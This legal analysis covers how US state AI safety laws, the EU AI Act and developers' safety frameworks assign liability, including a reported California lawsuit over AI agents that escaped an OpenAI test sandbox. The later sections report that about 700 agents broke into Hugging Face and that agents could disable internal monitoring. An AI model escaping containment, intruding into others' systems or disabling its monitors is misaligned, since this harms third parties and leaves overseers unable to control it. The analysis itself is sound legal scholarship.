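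An unfavourable report changes what the developer knows. Suppose the auditor finds in March that a third of the promised tests never ran. Statements the developer made in January in reliance on the faulty log may still qualify for the exception. If the developer repeats them in April without fixing the problem, it will struggle to show either good faith or reasonableness. It would resemble the driver in *SuperValu* who has just heard from a police officer what speed is unreasonable.

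The developer could still disagree with its auditor. In *Dayton Tire*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that an employer may hold a good-faith opinion that differs from an inspector's, and an auditor hired by the developer has less authority than an inspector. But Dayton Tire had to defend itself only against a charge of intentional disregard or indifference, whereas a developer using the Illinois exception would also need its view to be reasonable. A dated technical explanation of why the auditor was wrong would help much more than a general statement of confidence.

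The audit report does not decide whether the developer violated the law, and a clean audit is not a defence to a charge of breaking a framework. It would mainly help the developer argue for a smaller fine. But if the auditor lists deviations, that list would give the Attorney General a good starting point for a case.

Audits may be less strict than they appear for two reasons. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that the PCAOB's chairman criticised when that board dropped its independent reviewer. The developer also initially decides what to redact. SB 315 gives the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions", although another clause implies that officials may come to hold unredacted copies. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General could presumably demand the full version, which the developer must keep.

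Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This would help a company that intended to act on the results, but a company that did not would lose the ability to plead ignorance sooner. California's law would already apply to any claims the company made in the meantime.

Staff reports can have the same effect as an audit. California and Illinois require large developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety staff to report dangers and violations. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for officers and directors to avoid learning of a problem, as Wells Fargo's board did for years. New York's law has no such provision.

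### European fines for intentional or negligent breaches

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement applies to breaches of the provider's obligations under the Act, and also to withholding information, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The obligations began in August 2025, and the power to fine began on 2 August 2026.

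The maximum fine in Europe is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Proving that it was not negligent would therefore save it far more than any argument about severity in California, where the cap is $1 million.

Because negligence is enough for a fine under Article 101, a provider has to contest negligence as well as wilfulness. The obvious evidence is a well-designed policy that staff followed. In the example of the faulty log, the Commission would probably ask whether a careful developer would have checked that the tests had run. If so, the Commission could fine the provider despite its honest belief. If not, Article 101 would not allow a fine, though the three US states could still impose one.

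The leading ruling on what negligence means for a company concerns data protection. In 2019 Berlin's data-protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large property company, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court ended the case because German law required the authority to attribute the violation to an identified representative of the company. A higher German court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that requirement complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

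In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company without identifying a guilty individual. A company answers for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management neither took part in the violation nor knew of it. But the court rejected strict liability, so an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation. A violation meets that test if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law.

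The ruling interpreted a different law, but it drew on long-standing EU competition law, and Article 101 uses the same two words. The Court of Justice would therefore probably apply similar reasoning to AI. A developer could not protect itself as Tesco did, by blaming a manager too junior to represent the company. Legal advice would also protect it less than in the United States. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the same court held that a company could not escape a fine by showing that its lawyer had wrongly advised that its conduct was legal.

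A developer can reduce its uncertainty by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to writing a safety framework, carrying it out and keeping it up to date. The AI Act gives the Code three kinds of weight:

- A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes formal technical standards.
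- A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.
- When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments made under the Code.

None of these is a safe harbour. Only the formal standards will create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the obligations they cover. Signing the Code gives a provider an accepted way to prove its compliance and perhaps a lower fine. If the provider then ignores its commitments, its signature mainly serves as evidence that it knew what care required.

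The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, offered signatories some leniency at the start. In its published answers about the Code, the Commission said that if a signatory did not fully implement every commitment straight after signing, the AI Office would regard it as acting in good faith and work with it towards full compliance. The Commission also said that it would enforce all the obligations with fines from 2 August 2026.

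This promise concerned enforcement and created no defence in the Act itself. A signatory that was still implementing the Code in late 2025 could cite the promise if the Commission later criticised its conduct in that period. By late 2026, a provider would find it hard to attribute a missing safeguard to early implementation.

### An Illinois bill to shield developers from catastrophic claims

Another bill before the Illinois legislature, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), had a title similar to SB 315's but took the opposite approach. Its central clause was a liability shield for developers.

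The bill concerned "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions:

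- it did not intentionally or recklessly cause the harm;
- it had published a safety protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model;
- it had published a transparency report when it released the model.

The first condition excused negligence. In an ordinary lawsuit, victims can usually recover damages if they prove that a company carelessly caused their injuries. Under SB 3444, they could have recovered only if the developer had been reckless or had failed to meet one of the conditions about documents. The bill did not define recklessness or say which side had the burden of proof.

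The second condition in SB 3444 included no test of whether the protocol was adequate. The protocol had to include high-level summaries of the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. But one item required only a statement of "whether and how" the developer used outside evaluators, so a protocol that ruled them out would satisfy it. Another item was an illustrative summary of actions that the developer "may take" if a model crossed a danger threshold. The UK's bribery defence, by contrast, requires adequate procedures, and a jury decided that Skansen's were not adequate.

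The words "prior to the release" created another gap. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm once the model was in use, but the shield depended only on what the developer did before release. A company that later stopped monitoring would have kept its protection unless a court found it reckless.

Other clauses made the shield easier to obtain. A developer needed neither document if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This would have saved needless work on minor updates, but it would also have let a developer avoid the conditions for immunity by relying on its own reasonable forecast.

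A developer with a broadly similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that let a US federal agency test its models. The bill would then treat the developer as having "complied with subsection (a)", which contained all three conditions. Read literally, this might have included the condition about recklessness, letting a reckless developer gain immunity by signing the Code. A court would more likely have applied it only to the conditions about documents, because "complied" is an odd word for meeting a condition about state of mind. The wording could still have led to expensive litigation.

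A developer using the federal route had to certify its agreement to the Attorney General. A false certification violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty for it.

The best argument for the shield is that ordinary liability works badly for disasters on this scale. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the terrorist would be the main wrongdoer, and a court would have difficulty deciding how much the model had contributed. The damages could exceed everything the developer owned. A judgment larger than that adds no deterrence, but the threat of one may make insurance unobtainable. Supporters could add that the bill gave developers a reason to publish and follow their protocols, and that it preserved liability for those who deserved it most.

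The argument about bankruptcy has merit, but it supports compulsory insurance or a cap on damages better than complete immunity. A developer worth $100 billion can pay for a $5 billion disaster. Suppose a $20 million round of tests would cut the chance of such a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The tests would prevent $50 million in expected harm, so society would benefit if the developer ran them. Negligence law gives the developer a strong reason to do so, but under SB 3444 it could skip the tests as long as its protocol did not promise them and a court did not consider the decision reckless.

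Under Arlen and Kraakman's theory, a full defence has the same weakness. The bill also created a perverse incentive. The shield depended on adhering to the protocol, so every extra promise gave the developer another way to lose it, and a cautious lawyer would have advised promising less.

The threshold also produced strange results. If a careless developer's model enabled an attack that injured 99 people and did $900 million of damage, the victims could sue for negligence, but none of them could if the attack injured one more person. Although tort law sometimes limits damages in very large disasters, this threshold would have left the developer better off when the harm was greater.

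The argument that the shield would encourage transparency was stronger before other laws required transparency. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so SB 3444 would mostly have rewarded them for doing what they had to do. It would even have treated a developer as compliant if the developer complied with another state's substantially similar framework.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The California and New York laws have equivalent clauses. California lets safety staff sue a developer that violates its whistleblower protections, but none of the three laws gives people harmed by a model a right to sue for breaches of the law itself. They can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the developer cannot defeat it merely by showing that it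 followed its framework.

### Safe harbours already in force

Some states protect AI companies that manage their risks, though for smaller harms than SB 3444 covered. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few practices, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves. The Attorney General must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

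The Texas law also protects a company that discovers its own violation in ways that include feedback from others, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave) and following state agency guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency.

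This clause is closer than SB 3444 was to what Arlen and Kraakman recommended, because it protects a company for looking for violations rather than for publishing a document. But it does not expressly require the company to stop or correct the violations it finds. A court would probably resist protecting a company that discovered a violation and continued it, and the company's knowledge would make its intention easier to prove. The safe harbour also matters less than it might elsewhere, because most of the Texas bans apply only to intentional conduct and a careful company rarely needs it.

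Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots gives suppliers a defence to some claims if they have written a policy covering matters such as testing and risks to users, filed it with the state and complied with it. A supplier must therefore prove that it followed its policy, and because the state has a copy, the supplier cannot later substitute a more convenient version.

The frontier laws contain a different kind of safe harbour, based on federal rules. In California and New York, state officials may designate a federal standard for reporting safety incidents that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that declares that it intends to follow that standard satisfies the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the standard, but its other duties under the state law continue.

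The Illinois clause is broader than the other two but adds a condition. A developer that follows a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole Act, again to the extent that it meets the standard, but the standard must also require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. Under all three laws, a developer that chooses this route and then falls short of the federal standard has violated state law, and the clause contains no exception for good faith.

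## Whether an AI developer's safety framework would count as a reasonable policy

Under the three state AI laws, good faith does not excuse a developer that breaks its own safety framework. A sound framework might still reduce a state fine, help rebut a charge of negligence under the EU's AI Act, or be evidence of care in a lawsuit under an older law. In each setting, a tribunal would have to judge the framework much as other tribunals have judged the procedures of debt collectors and telemarketers. But an AI developer writes its own standard, can rewrite it, and works in a field with few settled practices.

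### What three developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) name capabilities that would make a model dangerous and describe what the developer will do if a model has them. Each developer tests its models for these capabilities.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model with "High" cyber capability removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that point OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

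Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to commit publicly not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). In February 2026 the company separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
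|---|---|---|---|
| At a dangerous threshold | Safeguards before deployment, or a halt to development at the Critical level | The company carries out its own listed plans | External deployment waits until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Rivals' conduct | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Anthropic promises to delay its models in some situations that depend on rivals | Rivals' models are one factor in deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable |
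| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, with board approval in some cases | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Changes to the text | Same process as other decisions, with a review at least once a year | The board approves changes, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect | Review at least once a year by corporate governance bodies |

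### Whether the frameworks fit the risks

Cases about procedures have often depended on whether the procedures fit the specific risk, and the frameworks do fairly well on this for biological weapons. Anthropic lists software that screens for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around its protections. These measures address an identified danger, and the company can test them.

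A safety framework fits the defence less well when a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI ties most of its safeguards at the High level to deployment. Google DeepMind requires mitigations against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. If a model escaped during a test, either company might resemble Receivables, the debt collector whose training did not cover an unread fax inbox.

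OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes far smaller harms. A developer could therefore fully follow a framework like OpenAI's and still have no plan for many of the catastrophes that the laws cover.

OpenAI dealt with this mismatch in May 2026 by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the lower legal thresholds and is the company's declared framework under SB 53. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the older document as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework, and calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary.

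A developer that breaks a promise made only in its wider policy has not necessarily violated the framework that state law requires it to follow. The wider policy would still be evidence of what the company thought a careful developer should do, though a tribunal should not penalise the company merely for aiming above the legal minimum.

Much of the wording is also loose. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Google DeepMind promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the document is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance. The developers' best answer is that nobody can yet specify the right safeguards for models that do not exist. That is a fair reason to leave the choice of safeguard open, but it does not excuse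 a company from recording how it made the choice. A tribunal could reasonably ask which tests the company ran, what result would have stopped the release, and who decided.

### Whether developers follow their frameworks

Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for checking its own compliance. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and an outside reviewer assesses roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether those procedures improved safety. OpenAI promises to investigate staff reports and correct any breaches it confirms. Google DeepMind reviews its own adherence at least annually, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls its governance section thin and notes its reliance on internal judgement.

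At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, but the chief executive can decide without it, as is normal in a company. If the chief executive overrode a warning from the group, OpenAI could hardly blame a disobedient employee, because the decision would count as the company's own even under the narrow English rule in *Tesco*.

Outsiders can sometimes show both whether staff follow a framework and whether it works. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that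 the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

That developer would resemble the tax firm that never reviewed its files but had conscientious preparers, because its controls were only partly responsible for the good result. The review would help the developer show that its conclusion was reasonable at the time. But the developer would then know of specific doubts about its methods, so relying on them for a more capable model would be harder.

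### Rivals and amendments

A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards on this ground only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind treats weak protections on similar public models as one reason to think its own release adds little risk.

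The argument is somewhat persuasive for a single release, but repeated use of it can justify a steady decline in safeguards. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further unguarded model adds half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after five more releases the chance is 4.5 percent. Under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court would not have to accept that pattern as reasonable just because the whole industry followed it. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows the decline, though each developer could still set its safeguards only slightly above the last developer's.

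A regulator would find it difficult to prove a breach of Anthropic's promises about competitors, since each depends on what Anthropic believed about its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall protection. It makes no firm promise to delay if competitors are careless, although it would "strongly consider" doing so.

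Amendments raise a similar problem. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that let the trust overseeing the company request outside reviews, but one in July reduced the group of employees guaranteed to see fully unredacted risk reports. Frequent amendment is not a sign of bad faith in a field that moves this fast, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that SB 53 stops developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments, though a developer can still abandon other safety promises openly.

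One earlier amendment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer changed its policy because it had learned something or to excuse a breach. As Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy, the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The company's case is fairly strong because it disclosed the lapse and gave a reason that others could assess, though a sceptic could reply that it had cured a breach by relaxing the rule.

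### An industry without settled practices

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. The policies share features such as capability thresholds, so a large developer without any thresholds would look careless. But these shared features reveal little about how demanding a developer's tests should be. METR (2025) also published a sample framework that developers can adapt, but warned that it was not state of the art and did not reduce risks to acceptable levels. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework, it called for standards that can adapt "as consensus best practices emerge", which implies that many have not emerged yet.

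A court could fill part of the gap with standards from older fields. Isolating a test system from the internet, limiting what a program can access and reading the alerts it triggers are ordinary computer security practices, and OpenAI cites established security standards in both of its frameworks. A developer would have a good argument that nobody knew how to measure a new kind of deception in a model, but a much weaker one that nobody knew to keep an experimental system away from other people's computers.

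### Test results as evidence of knowledge

A frontier developer's own documents often prevent it from arguing, as most firms accused of a wilful violation can, that it did not know about the danger. OpenAI prepares a report on each covered model's capabilities and, where a threshold requires it, a second report on the safeguards and their notable limitations. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers noteworthy departures from its earlier practices. These documents are good evidence that the company was diligent if it acts on them, but if it does not, they are good evidence that it knew about the danger.

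In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical cyber threshold. From then on, OpenAI could not plausibly deny knowing of that possibility, but this falls short of knowing that it was breaking its framework. The evidence was preliminary, and OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Thurston*, the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat a violation as wilful merely because the employer knew that a law might apply.

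The *Preparedness Framework* limits how long OpenAI could rely on that uncertainty, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. But OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, so the company might revise this promise, the strictest in the document, before it applied.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

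In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply.

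The argument depends on a table in the *Preparedness Framework* that has separate columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires High-standard protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The risks column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "[i]n conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

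OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and its experts agreed. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

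The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

The Midas Project's reading is better on the text alone. A condition in the description of a risk does not normally limit a requirement in another column. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a response for any model that reaches High in any tracked category.

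But OpenAI had two other arguments available. First, an appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the ways to show adequate protection against a misaligned model, so good enough tests might have satisfied the requirement instead of making it inapplicable. Second, the requirement concerns large-scale use inside the company, so a public release would not by itself prove a breach.

If OpenAI did misread its framework, an honest mistake would not excuse the violation under SB 53, though it might make the violation less severe. OpenAI would have a much better chance under a law that requires knowledge or recklessness because, as in *Safeco*, it could point to some basis in the text for its reading. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI wrote the unclear words itself, whereas Congress wrote those in *Safeco*. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted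 it, and a judge might do the same with a framework, since developers would otherwise gain from drafting badly.

Under *SuperValu*, a court would also look for evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed before the release. The company published its interpretation with the model, so its lawyers did not invent it later for a trial. But an internal message from January showing that staff considered the safeguards mandatory would badly damage its case.

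The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling has resolved the dispute. A similar complaint would be harder to bring now because the disputed requirement does not appear in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI has since declared as its framework under SB 53.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had told the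 state about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing.

The state makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, on the theory that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed the social value of unsafe testing. News accounts of the complaint, including AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), describe no separate claim under SB 53.

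SB 53 could still matter, because a practice that violates another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The state would then have to identify a promise that OpenAI broke. It could cite the line in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outside connections. OpenAI could answer that it had a sandbox, which failed, and that "by default" allows exceptions. The line also appears among measures against insider threats, not in a promise about how the company tests agents.

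The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack, and that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

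Whether OpenAI ignored a warning sign or missed it could decide whether its conduct was reckless or merely negligent. OpenAI's general warnings show that it understood the type of danger, but not that anyone knew this environment was insecure. Evidence that a manager had read about an earlier escape and let testing continue would be much stronger. The complaint also mentions an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That discovery came too late to prove what OpenAI knew in July, but it bears on anything the company did afterwards.

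As part of its case against OpenAI, the state alleges that the company gave misleading safety assurances when it told the public that it tested under strict controls with constant oversight. A safety framework can therefore hurt a developer even if nobody sues for breach of the framework itself.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. His first point is an argument from industry custom, which the state can readily answer by citing *The T.J. Hooper*. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI could show that careful developers had no practical way to prevent such escapes. The later improvements cannot show that the July controls were adequate, though they should count in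 OpenAI's favour when a court considers what to order. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Liability for unfair competition in California does not depend on intent, but wilfulness can affect the penalty. Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code allows up to $2,500 for each violation. The court must consider relevant circumstances when it sets the amount, including the wilfulness, seriousness, persistence and duration of the misconduct, and the defendant's wealth. Proof that OpenAI acted wilfully could move the penalty towards the maximum but could not raise the maximum.

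If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, it could impose at most $400,000. The state could try another way of counting violations, such as by the number of misleading statements or people affected. The other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. The state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it also seeks an order requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order could replace parts of OpenAI's own standard with requirements enforced by a judge.

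### Whose state of mind counts when an AI agent disobeys

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The rules of attribution assume that a person acted. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so courts have no obvious way under existing doctrine to treat its apparent intentions as the company's. To decide whether a violation was wilful, they would normally look at the people who built, instructed and supervised the agent.

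Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a damages claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Barring this defence does not make the defendant's conduct wilful.

A court could go further and treat an AI agent like a disobedient employee. Under the reasoning in *Hilton Hotels*, a company would be responsible if its agent broke into a computer while doing its assigned work, even if the company had told it not to. The argument for this is that the company chose to use the agent, gains from its work and is best placed to control it.

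Deciding what the agent knew is difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a prosecutor might quote a line in which an agent recognised that a system was off limits. But that line may not reflect what produced the action. Treating it as the company's knowledge would also give developers a reason not to keep these records, which are among the best tools for catching dangerous behaviour. Arlen and Kraakman identified the same problem with monitoring employees.

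The records are more useful as evidence of what people at the company could have learned. If an engineer reads an alert about an agent's escape and does nothing, the engineer's knowledge may count as the company's under the ordinary rules of attribution. If an automated monitor sends alerts that nobody reads, nobody knows of the escape, but leaving the alerts unread may be reckless if earlier ones had proved serious. A manager who suspected escapes and switched off the alerts to avoid confirming them would probably be wilfully blind.

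The workplace-safety defence of unpreventable employee misconduct provides a workable test for a developer's controls. The developer would have to show that it set clear limits for its agents, built them into training and instructions, looked for breaches, and acted on those it found by restricting or retraining the model, as an employer would discipline a worker. After dozens of similar incidents, it would struggle to show that the next one was unpreventable. In *Yates*, the Fifth Circuit considered whether the company could have foreseen a foreman's misconduct, and that test would lead to much the same result.

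Executives may also face claims. In a separate case about ChatGPT's effects on its users, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. Such a claim depends on what one person knew and decided, so it avoids the question of what the agent or the company knew.

### Three possible breaches

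Suppose a developer's declared framework contains specific promises about testing and monitoring. The table compares three ways the developer might break or avoid them.

| What happened | Breach of SB 53's duty to follow the framework | Wilful, if the law requires knowledge or reckless disregard | Chance of success with a procedures defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed test | Yes | No | Good |
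| A known gap in monitoring, left open | Yes | Probably | Poor |
| A safeguard deleted the day before release | Arguably not | Depends on whether another law required the safeguard | Poor |

**An isolated lapse.** The developer promises 40 tests before each release and releases ten models in a year. It misses one of the 400 tests because of a scheduling error. A routine review finds the omission within a week. The developer then runs the test, which the model passes, and records what happened. The developer has broken its framework, but the violation is very minor. Under the EU's AI Act, it could argue that it was not even negligent, since its own review caught the error.

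The answer would change if a manager had postponed the test on purpose. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 is a mild example, because the company explained that the extra time had let its staff improve the tests. Even a sensible delay of that kind is intentional, so a developer that expects to need more time should put an extension procedure in its framework.

Suppose a developer promises to monitor every AI agent it uses internally. In March, the head of safety learns from a report that the monitoring system misses a fifth of them and will take six weeks to repair. If she puts the report aside and lets the agents keep running, she knows that the company is breaking its promise. If harm followed in June, it would look like the result of a conscious choice, and because she is senior, her knowledge would probably count as the company's.

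If she instead restricts those agents, sets a deadline and tells the board, the company has much better evidence of good faith, but it is still knowingly in breach for six weeks unless it stops using the unmonitored agents altogether. The framework's wording could change this. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises either to keep following that description or to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations. A developer that made the same promise could avoid a breach by reporting the gap, though it might still be negligent for not closing it.

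Suppose tests on a Monday show that a new model has crossed a threshold, and the developer's framework requires a safeguard that would take three months to build. The chief executive deletes the requirement on Tuesday, the company releases the model on Wednesday, and it publishes the change with a short justification four weeks later. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it had followed the framework in force. But if it told customers on Wednesday that it followed its published framework, which still contained the requirement, that statement would be hard to defend as honest and reasonable.

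The amendment would look less like an evasion if the developer had found that the safeguard did not work, recorded the evidence, and published a replacement before the release. The difference is easier to tell under a rule like Anthropic's, where the board approves changes and the company publishes them by their effective date.

The deletion would help the company much less under a law that sets its own standard. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their frameworks contain. If the missing safeguard was needed to meet that duty, the company would still be in breach, and Monday's test results and Tuesday's deletion would be strong evidence that it acted intentionally.
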